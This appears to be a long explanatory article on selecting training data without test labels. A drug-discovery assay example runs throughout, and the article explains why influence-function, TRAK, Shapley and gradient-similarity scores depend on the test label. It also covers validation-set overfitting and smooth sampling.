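# Selecting training data without test labels under distribution shift

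## Choosing training data before the test labels exist

Training data selection means choosing which labelled examples a machine-learning model should learn from when using all of them would be unwise. A labelled example pairs an input, such as a photograph or the structure of a molecule, with the correct answer, called its label. A common method is to estimate how much each example helps or hurts the model on some test cases, delete the ones that hurt, and train again. The estimate requires the correct labels for those test cases, which often do not exist yet. People usually want a model because they do not have these labels.

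Suppose a drug discovery laboratory is about to set up a new assay, an experiment that measures the activity of molecules under a stated protocol. This assay will measure how strongly each of several hundred candidate molecules blocks a certain enzyme. Testing costs money, so the chemists want a model to predict which candidates are active and to test those first. For training, they have older assays on the same enzyme, some their own and some from ChEMBL, a public database of published measurements. A few of these followed nearly the same protocol as the planned assay. Others used a different temperature, buffer or detection method, and some probably contain mistakes.

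Keeping only the best-matching old assay would rarely leave enough data to learn from. Landrum and Riniker (2024), in *Combining IC50 or Ki Values from Different Sources*, counted more than 85,000 assays in ChEMBL that report an IC50, the concentration at which a compound halves a biological response. More than 60,000 of them cover fewer than ten compounds, and only 54 cover more than 500. The chemists therefore have to choose which assays to combine.

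All the older measurements form the training pool, the labelled examples from which a training set may be chosen. The target is the distribution, or the particular inputs, on which the trained model will be used. Here, it is the candidate molecules as the new assay will measure them. A distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs, and with which labels. A validation set consists of labelled examples that the chemists keep out of training and use to score or select data. It might not resemble the target.

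AstraZeneca faced a version of this problem around the start of 2017, when it moved its routine ion channel tests to a faster instrument. One of the channels, hERG, matters to every drug developer because it is linked to heart risks. In *Machine Learning Strategies When Transitioning between Biological Assays*, Arvidsson McShane, Ahlberg and colleagues (2021) describe the company's options. It could train on the new assay alone and accept a poor model until enough results came in, or it could pool old and new results despite known differences between them. The data for classifying compounds as active or inactive on hERG included about 64,000 compounds from the old assay and about 4,800 from the new one.

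### Removing an example and training again

Data attribution is the attempt to measure how much each piece of training data influences a model's behaviour. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu et al., 2025) divides the task into three choices: which behaviour to explain, which pieces of data to attribute it to, and how to measure their influence. In data selection, the behaviour is usually the loss, a number that grows as the model's prediction moves away from the correct label. The pieces are usually single examples, but they can be as small as a fragment of a word or as large as a dataset. For the chemists, a whole assay is a natural unit because they would probably keep or drop all of its data together.

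The measure is based on an experiment that one could, in principle, run. One would train the model on the whole pool and record its loss on a test molecule, then remove one training example, retrain from scratch, and record the loss on the same molecule. If the loss fell, the model was better off without that example. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, call this approach straightforward yet impractical, because it takes a new training run for each example, or about 64,000 runs for AstraZeneca's old hERG data. Attribution methods therefore estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining. Influence functions, the best-known family, do so by calculating how a tiny change in one example's weight would shift the parameters of an already trained model.

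An attribution score estimates how a model's loss or output on given examples would change if a training example were removed or given more weight. Researchers use different sign conventions. Deng and colleagues read a positive score as support for the behaviour in question, while Zhu and Cangelosi define the score as the change in loss when an example gains weight, so a positive score means the example raises the loss. The word "harmful" is less ambiguous than the sign. A training example is harmful if removing it is estimated to lower the loss on a stated set of examples. Whether an example is harmful depends on that set. An assay run at pH 9 may be harmful for predicting results at pH 7 but the best data available for predicting other results at pH 9.

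Scoring examples one at a time also misses how they interact. If the pool holds two copies of the same wrong measurement, removing one changes little because the other remains, but removing both may change a lot. Anyone who deletes the worst-scoring tenth of a pool assumes that the separate effects roughly add up. Deng and colleagues note that methods for scoring groups of examples often make this assumption explicitly.

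### How training data can make a model worse

The simplest cause is a wrong label. Landrum and Riniker threw out pairs of ChEMBL measurements that differed by exactly a factor of a thousand, reasoning that somebody had most likely copied one value from an earlier publication and got the units wrong. A model that trains on such a record learns a wrong value for that molecule, and probably for chemically similar molecules too.

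Labels can also be correct but not comparable, because they were measured under different conditions. Behnam, Cavalli and colleagues (2025) report in *Decoding of Inconsistent Biological Data* that the drug boceprevir's IC50 against the main protease, an enzyme the COVID-19 virus needs, differed fourfold depending on the composition of the buffer. They also compared inhibitors of a dengue virus protease under two sets of conditions. One inhibitor's IC50 changed by less than a factor of two and another's by a factor of 68. Chemists therefore can't correct old data by multiplying every value by the same constant, and even the ranking of the molecules can change between protocols.

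Data can also be irrelevant, which is harder to notice because the data itself has no errors. Training lowers the average loss over the whole training set, so many examples unlike the target can make the model fit cases it will never be used on. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) found this in intensive-care records, where adding patients from other hospitals sometimes made predictions worse for the hospital of interest. They explain this as a trade-off between the benefit of more data and the harm from making the training set less like the target.

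Training data that resembles the target does not guarantee better accuracy either. In *When More is Less*, a 2023 study of hospital data, adding records from the same hospital used for evaluation lowered accuracy on the worst-served group of patients in 43% of cases.

That figure covers one group, not all patients, so average accuracy may well have risen in some of those cases. The proposed explanation is spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in the training data only because of how the data were collected. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, gives an example. A start-up developing a blood test for a disease of older men took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet while learning almost nothing about the disease.

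### Explaining a finished model, and choosing data for a future one

Attribution was first used to explain existing models. An engineer notices a wrong prediction, looks up the right answer, and asks which training examples contributed to the error. This work is retrospective, and the engineer already has the model, the input and the correct label needed to do it. Prospective selection means choosing training data before the test labels are known, which is the chemists' situation.

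Suppose that dropping an old assay from the training data would raise the model's estimate that a candidate molecule is active from 40% to 70%. The assay was hurting the prediction if the molecule is active and helping it if the molecule is inactive. The chemists can calculate this change today, but they won't know whether it is an improvement until they have run the experiment.

When test labels don't exist yet, the usual substitute is labels from a validation set. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) describes an offline procedure that trains a model in full, scores the training data by their effect on a held-out validation set, and retrains from scratch on the selected part. In *AssayMatch*, a method that chooses among assays by their written descriptions, Fan and Barzilay (2025) point out that such procedures assume the validation and test sets come from the same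 distribution. This is a strong assumption for an assay with a new protocol.

Sometimes the test labels exist, but the person choosing the training data has no access to them. For example, the drug-discovery group ASAP Discovery used measurements it had not yet disclosed as the blind test for a prediction contest, Polaris' *antiviral potency 2025*. Researchers who study prospective selection mostly imitate this arrangement with old data by hiding the test labels during selection and using them only to grade the result. The imitation is fair as long as no information about the labels leaks into the selection, which would happen if the researchers used test scores to decide how much data to delete.

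### Three kinds of shift

The amount of error introduced by borrowed labels depends on how the target data differs from the labelled data. Any such difference is a distribution shift, and the literature distinguishes three simple kinds.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learns from daytime images and then works at night, when pedestrians look different but still have the same label.

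Under label shift, class frequencies change, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. For example, more patients have influenza during an epidemic, but the illness produces the same symptoms as before.

Under concept shift, the same input has a different label, or different label probabilities, in the target data than in the training data. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of a newspaper dividing articles into local and world news, which depends on where the newspaper is. A report on a city council is local news in that city but world news on another continent.

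These kinds of shift overlap more than their definitions suggest. In the epidemic, a cough is stronger evidence of influenza than it was before, so label shift also changes what an input implies, but correcting for the class frequencies is enough to fix this. Some authors call label shift "prior probability shift", and some extend the term to cases where an entirely new class appears.

A change of assay can combine all of these. AstraZeneca had tested 1,169 compounds in both hERG assays, and 78.2% kept their label as active or inactive, while the other 21.8% changed label. Noise around the cut-off may explain some of those changes, but probably not all, since the old assay's values were on average 2.54 micromolar higher. Actives also made up 30% of the old data and 45% of the new, and the old compounds seemed to cover a wider range of chemistry.

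We can learn nothing about the target from labelled data drawn elsewhere unless we assume something about how the two distributions are related. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a target with exactly the same pictures of cats and dogs but every label reversed, a change that no quantity of unlabelled pictures would reveal. Even the milder assumption of covariate shift, that only the inputs have changed, cannot be tested directly from the observed data when the target has no labels, as Ulichney and Coston (2026) note in *Beyond the Training Distribution*.

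### What a selector may know about the target

The chemists usually know at least one of the following about the new assay, and often several.

- Labelled examples from the target. They may have run a small first batch of candidates under the new protocol. *ADMET-EvO* (2026) belongs here: this software agent for predicting how drugs behave in the body selects outside training records separately for each property and checks the choice on validation data.
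- Labelled examples from elsewhere, such as the results of an older assay that somebody judges to be close enough.
- The target's inputs without labels. The chemists can write down the structures of the candidate molecules long before they test any of them, just as a hospital has its patients' records before it knows the outcomes.
- Only a description of the target, for instance the written protocol. This can be worth more than it sounds. Measurements of the same compound on the same protein vary a good deal, and clearly less once one takes the assay's context into account, according to *Toward Assay-Aware Bioactivity Model(er)s*.
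- Nothing at all. That leaves general housekeeping, such as removing duplicates and obvious unit errors, with no way to tell which of the sound data suit the purpose.

Only the first of these supplies the labels that an attribution score needs. The others rely on an assumption instead: that an older assay ranks the training data as the new one would, that a molecule's activity does not depend on which assay measures it, that a model's own predictions are good enough to use as labels, or that similar protocols give compatible results. For each assumption, we would want to know how it can fail and whether data chosen using it train a better model than the whole pool or a random subset of the same size.

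## How the test label determines an attribution score

An influence function's estimate uses the test example's correct label in only one place, but for a yes-or-no prediction, that label determines which training examples look helpful and which harmful.

### From deletion to a formula

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until the average loss over the n training examples is as low as possible. The gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter increases. Where the average loss is lowest, its gradient is zero, so the gradients of the individual examples cancel out.

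Suppose we delete training example i, whose gradient is gᵢ. It contributed gᵢ/n to the average, so the gradient of what remains is −gᵢ/n instead of zero, and slightly different parameters now fit best. How different they are depends on the curvature of the average loss, which a matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian H, describes. Where the loss curves steeply, the other examples hold the parameters almost in place. Where it is nearly flat, deleting one example can move them a long way. If we treat the loss as a quadratic bowl and jump to the bottom of the new bowl, we get

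change in parameters ≈ H⁻¹gᵢ / n

To find out what this does to the test example, we multiply the movement of each parameter by the matching entry of the test gradient, gₜ, and add up the products:

change in test loss ≈ gₜᵀH⁻¹gᵢ / n

The score is positive for helpful examples and negative for harmful ones. Koh and Liang (2017) brought this old statistical result into modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Their version has a minus sign because they measure the effect of giving an example more weight, whereas deleting it changes its weight by −1/n.

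They also checked the estimate by retraining. They chose a test image that a logistic regression model for handwritten digits had misclassified and found the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on it. They then retrained the model without each of the 500 in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, which is rarely true of a neural network. Zhu and Cangelosi describe the usual fix, which is to replace H with an approximation that has no negative curvature and add a small constant to its diagonal so that it can be inverted. Deng and colleagues cite evidence that the estimates are still sensitive to the network's size and training settings. Changing H in this way does not affect gₜ, the term through which the test label enters the score.

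### Three factors, one with the test label in it

Logistic regression shows this most clearly. The logit, a weighted sum of an input's features, determines a probability p between 0 and 1. For the chemists, p is the model's predicted probability that a molecule is active, and the label y is 1 for an active molecule and 0 for an inactive one. The gradient of the loss on a molecule with features x is (p − y)x, where p − y is the residual, the model's prediction minus the correct label.

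Putting this gradient into the formula for both the test molecule and the training molecule gives

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) × (pₜ − yₜ) × (pᵢ − yᵢ) × xₜᵀH⁻¹xᵢ

Apart from 1/n, this is the test residual times the training residual times a kind of similarity between the two molecules.

The training residual is large when the model fits a training molecule badly. Koh and Liang point out that outliers can therefore dominate the fit. A training molecule that the model predicts correctly and with confidence gets a score close to zero, even if its data are good.

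The similarity depends only on the inputs once the model has been fitted. In logistic regression, H is an average over the training molecules of p(1 − p) times the products of their features, so no label appears in it. (The training labels did shape the model that supplies p, but the test labels had no part in that.)

This similarity can differ from visual resemblance. Koh and Liang trained a model to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7 and scored the training images for one test image of a 7. When they left H out of the formula, every training 7 appeared helpful and every 1 appeared harmful, because pixel brightness is never negative and so all images counted as similar. When they included H, many of the training 7s were harmful. By this measure, those 7s were very different from the test image, and training on them lowered the model's predicted probability that the test image was a 7.

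The chemists could compute nearly all of this before running the new assay. They have everything except yₜ: the candidates' structures, the fitted model, its prediction for each candidate and all the training residuals.

### The same molecule with two possible labels

Suppose the model gives one candidate a probability of 0.8 of being active. Two molecules in the training pool, A and B, each have a similarity of 1 to this candidate, and the model gives each a probability of 0.5 of being active. A was active in the old assay, so its residual is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. B was inactive, so its residual is +0.5. The table shows the estimated change in the candidate's loss after deleting A or B alone, multiplied by n to keep the numbers readable.

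| Deleted molecule | Training residual | If the candidate is active (test residual −0.2) | If the candidate is inactive (test residual +0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| B | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.4 |

If the candidate is active, B is the harmful example and the chemists should delete it, but if the candidate is inactive, they should delete A instead. The same applies to a pool of thousands of molecules. The test residual multiplies every score, so changing its sign reverses the whole ranking, and the molecule that seemed most valuable becomes the first one to delete. The label also affects the size of the scores, which are four times larger here if the model was wrong.

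The retrained model is the same in both columns: deleting A lowers the candidate's logit by 0.5/n and its probability by about 0.08/n.

The reversal would occur even without the approximation. Suppose the chemists could delete each training molecule in turn, retrain any classifier they like, and record the new probability that the candidate is active. A higher probability always means a lower loss if the candidate is active and a higher loss if it is inactive. Sorting the training molecules by loss therefore gives either the same order as sorting them by probability or the reverse, and the chemists need the label to know which.

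A model that predicts potency as a number has the same problem. For a linear model with squared-error loss, the formula again contains a test residual, which is now the predicted potency minus the measured potency. Training data that slightly raises the prediction is helpful if the measured potency is above the prediction and harmful if it is below.

In practice, the chemists would want good predictions for several hundred candidates. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) defines the score for a whole test set in the usual way, as the sum of the scores for its members. Getting one label wrong reverses the sign of only that candidate's term, so the overall ranking may stay the same. But some terms can be much larger than others. Suppose ten candidates each have a predicted probability of 0.9 and a similarity of 1 to molecule A. Nine are active, and each adds 0.05 to A's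 score, for a total of 0.45. The tenth is inactive and subtracts 0.45, which brings A's score to zero. The labels that contradict the model's predictions affect the sum most, and the chemists are least likely to guess those labels correctly in advance.

### The label in TRAK, datamodels and Data Shapley

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) extends the logistic regression formula to neural networks. It approximates the network near its final parameters by a linear function, which turns the problem into a logistic regression whose features are the gradients of the network's output. A large network has millions of these features, so TRAK compresses them with a random matrix that roughly preserves the similarities between examples. It then applies a simplified version of the formula, averages the results over several networks trained on random parts of the data, and sets the smallest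 scores to zero.

The output they attribute is the margin, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. Using the margin lets them treat a problem with many classes as a single yes-or-no problem, instead of studying every pair of classes. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has a thousand classes and so about a million pairs. They justify using the margin by saying that "we always have labels available (even for test examples)", but test labels are not available in prospective selection.

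With only two classes, their method can use the logit instead, which depends on the input alone. The scores then show which training examples raise the logit, but deciding whether raising it is good still requires the label.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) converts a change in margin to a change in loss by multiplying it by p − 1, where p is again the probability of the correct class. In the example above, deleting A changes the margin by −0.5/n if the candidate is active and by +0.5/n if it is inactive, because the correct class is different. Multiplying by 0.8 − 1 in the active case and 0.2 − 1 in the inactive case gives the +0.1 and −0.4 in the table.

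The examples that Park and colleagues publish are consistent with this. For randomly chosen test inputs, nearly all of the most helpful training examples have the same label as the test input, and nearly all of the most harmful have a different one. One test input pairs a question about a folk-rock band's genre with a sentence that answers it, so the correct label is "yes". Its most helpful training example is another question about music, labelled "yes". The most harmful is a question about Madonna's first genre, labelled "no". If the test label had been "no", we would expect the two training examples to swap roles.

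Datamodels produce the same kind of score but require more computation. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the pool and record each model's output on the test input. They then fit a linear regression that predicts this output from which examples were in the subset, and each training example's coefficient is its score. Park and colleagues treat datamodels as the standard to match, but accurate scores may take tens or even hundreds of thousands of training runs. TRAK came close to datamodels' accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation.

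Researchers use the test label only after those training runs, and only if the output they record is the loss or the margin of the correct class. A laboratory could store every model's probabilities for every candidate and compute the scores once the assay results arrived, but that would be too late to use the scores to prepare for the assay.

Data Shapley borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The method adds training examples to an empty set one at a time in a random order and retrains the model after each addition. An example's value is the average improvement in the model's performance when that example is added, taken over all possible orders. *Data Shapley* (2019) notes that performance usually means the negative of the summed loss over a test set, so an example's value can be split into one value for each test point. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*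 (2022) includes the test inputs and their correct targets in the definition.

Changing the test label reverses the result here too. Suppose performance is accuracy on a single yes-or-no test input. Any model that is right under one label is wrong under the other, so every improvement becomes an equally large deterioration, and every training example's value changes sign. This holds exactly for any learning algorithm. If we measure performance by loss instead, each improvement still becomes a deterioration, but of a different size, so the averages need not be exact opposites.

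In-Run Data Shapley avoids the repeated retraining by scoring examples during a single training run. At each training step, it divides the fall in validation loss among the examples. To a first approximation, an example's share is proportional to the dot product of its gradient and the gradient of the validation loss. Computing the validation loss requires the validation labels, so the score depends on them from the first step.

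### Choosing fine-tuning data for language models

Much of the work on fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing language model further on examples of the behaviour they want, relies on the same product of gradients. A target example consists of a prompt and a correct answer, which serves as the label. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that the total fall in the loss on the target examples during training is the product of the target examples' gradient and the training examples' gradients, summed over training and weighted by the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

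Gradients change as the model learns, and nobody knows in advance how they will change during a training run. *LESS* (2024), a widely used selection method, therefore relies on a short preliminary run. At several saved stages of this run, it compares the gradient of each candidate training example with the gradient of each target example, adjusts for the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates), and adds up the similarities. Developers then keep the training examples with the highest totals. The comparison uses only the direction of the gradients, not their size. Nikdan, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* that examples with short answers tend to have larger gradients, so a comparison that included size would favour them.

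A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The gradient at each position starts from the difference between these probabilities and the target values, which are 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token. This difference is the residual from logistic regression, with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. TRAK extends to language models in a similar way. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) describes a version that averages the correct token's margin over all positions.

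When there are many possible answers, changing which one is correct changes the ranking of training examples but doesn't simply reverse it. The probabilities of all the answers add up to one, so a training example that makes some answers more likely must make others less likely, and it can't improve the prediction for every possible correct answer.

Part of the target gradient may still be the same whichever answer is correct. LESS compared training examples with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and found no negative similarities. It did find some for two other target tasks, with no obvious pattern. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model's first adjustments to a new task may mostly concern its format. If so, some training examples could get high attribution scores for MMLU because they teach the model to reply in the expected form, and wrong answers in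 that form might select them almost as well. Such scores would help select examples in the right style, but not distinguish accurate examples from inaccurate ones.

Most of this work assumes that developers have a few correct answers for the target task. Nikdan and colleagues use between 8 and 500 examples for each of six tasks, and select 10,000 training examples from a pool of 200,000. Their selection beat a random one by an average of 2.3 percentage points on Llama2-7B, where it matched training on all the data, but by only 0.18 points on Qwen2.5-3B. They list the need for a target dataset as a limitation and suggest that a small set of high-quality examples might replace it, but leave this to future work.

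*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan et al., 2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, also draws the labelled examples for fine-tuning from the task it will test the model on. For the chemists, eight labelled examples would be a small first batch in the new assay, while five hundred would probably be the entire list of candidates.

Attribution scores can be unreliable even when the labels are right. Yang and colleagues ran LESS several times with the same pool and target examples, changing only the data for the preliminary run. The top 500 choices of any two runs overlapped by between 7% and 67%. Models trained on the selected data scored from 57.35 to 62.57 on a question-answering task, while training on the whole pool gave 62.25.

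### Attributing an output instead of a loss

Attribution does not always need a correct label, because the attributed quantity does not have to be a loss. The software library *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) lets a user choose another quantity, such as the logit. For logistic regression, this removes the test residual from the formula, leaving the training residual and the similarity. The chemists can therefore learn today that deleting A would lower the candidate's logit by 0.5/n.

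*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applies this idea to text classifiers by scoring training examples against the label the model predicted. A positive score means that deleting the training example would make the model less confident in its prediction. The calculation is the same whether or not the prediction is correct.

Attribution scores for text generated by a language model are computed in the same way, with the generated words in place of the correct answer. This helps someone who wants to know where a statement came from. Jiao and colleagues include a task like this, where the method has to find the training examples that support a fact in the model's output. The method would find the training examples behind a false statement just as readily.

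Someone has to decide whether an output should become stronger or weaker, because its scores don't determine this. That decision serves as a label. In another task from Jiao and colleagues, the aim is to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among about 10,000 harmless conversations, starting from prompts and responses that people have already labeled unsafe. The task became much harder when the harmless data included refusals of toxic requests, because these look like the unsafe examples but train the model to respond in the opposite way.

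One way to supply the missing sign is to treat the model's own prediction as the correct label, called a pseudo-label, but the sign is then only as reliable as the prediction. Methods from experimental design square the similarity so that its sign no longer matters, but they measure how uncertain a prediction is instead of how wrong it is.

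## Overfitting to a validation set from the same distribution

Suppose the chemists pick 100 candidate molecules at random, run them through the new assay, and use the results as their validation set. These labels come from the target, so the validation set and the remaining candidates follow the same distribution. Choosing training data with these labels can still go wrong, because 100 molecules are a small sample and every measurement contains some error.

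Some training data lower the validation loss on those 100 molecules because they reflect how the enzyme behaves. Other data lower it by luck, because they shift the model's predictions in the same direction as the measurement errors. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 training examples from a pool of 1,000, so some choices will match the errors well, and a search for the lowest validation loss will tend to find them. This is overfitting. It usually happens when a model with many parameters fits the noise in a small training set, but here the choice of training data is fitted to the noise in the validation set.

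*DAVED* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a validation set of one example. Training data selected with this set will resemble that example, and the resulting model will be of little use for anything else.

### A lower bound on the damage

They also prove that larger validation sets can have a milder version of the same problem. In their setting, the label is a weighted sum of d features plus random noise with variance σ², and the loss is the squared error. The selector has n_val validation examples from the same distribution as the test examples, and picks the training subset that gives the lowest validation loss. Lu and colleagues compare the resulting test error with that of the best possible subset, which one could find only by knowing the test labels. In the worst case, and with high probability,

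excess test error ≥ c × σ² × d / n_val

where c is a fixed positive number.

The right-hand side also appears in ordinary regression. If the chemists ignored the pool and fitted the linear model to the validation set alone, errors in estimating the d weights would add about σ²d/n_val to the test error. So in the worst case, using the validation set to select from a large pool is no better, apart from the constant, than training on the validation set alone.

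With 30 features and 100 validation labels, σ²d/n_val is 0.3σ². Even a perfect model has a squared error of σ² because of the noise, so this would be 30% above the minimum. With 1,000 validation labels it would be 3%. Fitting the same 30 weights to 10,000 sound training examples from the target distribution would add only about 0.3%.

The proof uses the fact that different subsets of a large pool can produce many different models, so selecting a subset amounts to selecting a set of weights. Lu and colleagues consider many possible relations between features and label that are too similar to distinguish reliably using n_val noisy labels, so any method of choosing among them will often be wrong. More features allow more such relations. With more validation labels, only very similar relations remain hard to distinguish, and mistaking one for another causes a smaller error.

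Lu and colleagues do not calculate c, so the figure of 0.3σ² is not a prediction for any real laboratory. If c were 0.01, the 30% increase would shrink to 0.3%. The bound also describes the worst case, and an ordinary pool may do much less damage. In the short version of the theorem, the training data come from the same distribution as everything else, but the version they prove also allows for the worst possible training inputs.

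The argument also depends on the choice of subset making a large difference to the model. Training on the whole pool regardless of the scores gives no excess error by this measure, because the model is always the same. Buying ten examples out of 1,000 is therefore probably riskier than deleting the worst 5% of a pool. Lu and colleagues bought small amounts of data using 100 validation labels. Several validation-based methods did worse than random choice on some datasets, but every validation-based method they could run on a set of drug reviews beat random choice.

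### Spending 2,000 clean labels on selection or on training

Selection may be no better than training on the validation labels, in which case the chemists might as well train on them. *CAVA* (Mai, Lin and Nguyen, 2026) compared these two uses of the same labels and found a large advantage for selection, in a setting where much of the pool was badly wrong.

Mai and colleagues studied complementary labels, which name a class that an image does not belong to. These labels take little effort to collect, because a person can see at a glance that a photograph does not show a truck. Some are wrong because they name the image's true class. They gave a complementary label to each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, and made about a quarter of the labels wrong.

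Training on a pool like this without selection gives worse accuracy than guessing. The label names the true class for 25% of the images and each of the nine other classes for only about 8.3%, so a model that learns to avoid the classes named most often will avoid the correct one. When Mai and colleagues trained on the whole pool, accuracy was 1.19%, compared with 10% for guessing.

Mai and colleagues' method compares each image in the pool with 2,000 correctly labelled validation images. If an image looks most like the class that its label rules out, the label is probably wrong. The model then trains on the suspicious images as ordinary examples of the class their labels name, and on the rest as before. The validation images came from the test split, with equal numbers from each class. Mai and colleagues measured accuracy on the remaining 8,000 test images, so there was no meaningful shift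 between the two sets.

| Use of the 2,000 clean labels | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training a network from scratch | 71.52% | 43.08% |
| Selection, with image features learned from the pool's correct labels | 91.57% | 75.34% |
| Selection, with features from CLIP | 87.91% | 67.37% |

CIFAR-20 is a harder dataset with 20 broader classes. The middle row overstates how well selection works, because the network that supplied the image features was trained on the correct labels of the same 50,000 images. CLIP, a general-purpose image model, was not trained on those labels, so the last row is a better guide. Even there, selection benefits from CLIP's earlier training and from 50,000 cheap labels, while the network in the first row was trained from scratch on only the 2,000.

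Training on the validation set can also be a way to select data. Mai and colleagues report that an ordinary classifier trained on the validation set finds the wrong labels as well as their method does. A laboratory could therefore train a model on its clean labels and use it to check the cheap ones.

Selection needed few labels. With CLIP features, accuracy was 82.92% with 50 validation images (five per class) and 87.91% with 2,000. Forty times as many labels should have helped much more if noise in the validation labels had been the main source of error. The task was probably easy because the errors were gross, such as a label that rules out "truck" on a picture of a truck. The chemists' equivalent would be finding potencies that are off by a factor of a thousand. Deciding which of two sound assays better matches the new one is closer to the hard case in the theorem.

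### Deleting the worst-scoring 5% from 14 datasets

Results on ordinary data were more mixed. In *Less Is Better*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2019) trained logistic regression models on 14 datasets, ranging in size from 683 breast-cancer records to about 100 million records from a company's recommender system. They used influence functions to score every training example by its effect on a validation set, deleted the 5% with the worst scores, and retrained.

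They then measured the loss on a separate test set. Many earlier experiments had used the validation set both to score the data and to judge the retrained model, which would hide any overfitting.

Deletion lowered the test loss on five datasets and raised it on nine. The table gives the average log loss for six of these datasets. The last column shows Wang and colleagues' gentler method, which also keeps 95% of the data.

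| Dataset | Examples | Features | All data | Worst 5% deleted | Smooth sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-cancer | 683 | 10 | 0.0914 | 0.0785 | 0.0803 |
| News20 | 19,954 | 1,355,192 | 0.5130 | 0.5072 | 0.5075 |
| Skin-nonskin | 245,057 | 3 | 0.3527 | 0.4830 | 0.3527 |
| Covertype | 581,012 | 54 | 0.6936 | 0.7745 | 0.6876 |
| Avazu-site | 25,832,830 | 1,000,000 | 0.4499 | 0.5736 | 0.4486 |
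| Company | about 100 million | about 10 million | 0.1955 | 0.1964 | 0.1953 |

A model that gives every example a probability of 50% has a log loss of 0.693. On Covertype, a dataset of forest types, the model trained on all the data did no better than this, and deleting training data made it clearly worse. The improvement on breast-cancer is large in relative terms, but the test set can have had only a few hundred records, so some of the improvement may be luck.

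Wang and colleagues blame the failures on too much confidence in the validation set. If noise in the validation labels were the cause, deletion should do the most damage on datasets with many features and few validation examples. But deletion helped on News20, a collection of newsgroup posts with over a million features and fewer than 6,000 validation examples. It raised the loss by 37% on Skin-nonskin, which has three features and probably tens of thousands of validation examples. The number of features is only a rough guide to overfitting, since these models also penalize large weights, but a model with three features seems very unlikely to overfit that many labels so badly.

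How the test sets were split from the training data may therefore matter. For the public datasets, the validation set was a random 30% of the training data, so the two had the same distribution. Wang and colleagues do not state how they obtained the test sets. If they also drew them at random, there was no shift, and we need another explanation for skin-nonskin. If the test examples came from a different part of the file or a later date, the experiment mixes overfitting with distribution shift.

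The paper does describe the split for the company's data: seven days for training, one for validation and one for testing. What users click on changes from day to day, so some shift is likely. The two Avazu datasets also record ad clicks, and splitting them by date would have the same effect.

Inaccurate scores are another possible cause. Wang and colleagues assume that each deletion has a small effect and that the effects add up, but on the larger datasets they deleted thousands of examples at once. In some of their experiments, though, deletion did very well on the validation set and then failed on the test set. In those cases the scores were right about which data to remove to lower the validation loss, which leaves overfitting or shift as the explanation.

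The chemists could tell these causes apart by scoring the training data with only half of their 100 labelled molecules and holding out the other half. If retraining on the selected data does not lower the loss on the scoring half, the scores were wrong. If it lowers the loss there but not on the held-out half, the selection has overfitted. If it lowers the loss on both halves but not on candidates tested months later, the target has probably changed. This check leaves only 50 labels for scoring, which makes overfitting more likely.

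### Sampling instead of deleting

The alternative that Wang and colleagues propose is to give every training example a chance of staying. They write φ for an example's score, where a positive value means that giving the example more weight would raise the validation loss. The simplest rule keeps everything with φ at or below zero and deletes the rest. Their best-performing alternative keeps each example with probability

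π = 1 / (1 + exp(αφ / R))

where R is the difference between the largest and smallest scores, and α controls how strongly the scores matter.

With R = 1 and α = 5, an example with a score of −0.02 has a 52% chance of staying, and one with +0.02 has a 48% chance. The simple rule would always keep the first and remove the second, although the difference between them may be only noise. An example with a score of +0.5 has only about an 8% chance of staying, so the sampling still removes most of the data that look very harmful.

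This should still lower the validation loss. At the end of training, the gradients of the training examples cancel out, so their scores sum to zero. Any rule that gives less weight to examples with higher scores will then reduce the estimated loss, as long as the estimates are accurate.

Smooth sampling gave a lower test loss than the full data on 12 of the 14 datasets, tied on skin-nonskin and was slightly worse on one. The improvement was under 1% on eight of those 12. When Wang and colleagues flipped 40% of the training labels, the advantage of selection grew, which agrees with the finding from complementary labels that selection helps most when the pool contains many serious errors.

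Part of the method's safety may come from relying only lightly on the scores. Wang and colleagues report that the method moved the model's parameters about as little as random sampling did, with most of the probabilities close to one half. They considered values of α from 0.1 to 50 but do not explain how they chose among them. If the test results played any part in that choice, smooth sampling had an advantage over deletion.

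They also give a theoretical guarantee for distributions close to the training distribution P. They measure how far another distribution Q is from P by the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average of (Q(x)/P(x) − 1)² over examples x drawn from P. If one family of molecules grows from 10% to 20% of the data while the others keep their relative proportions, the divergence is about 0.056.

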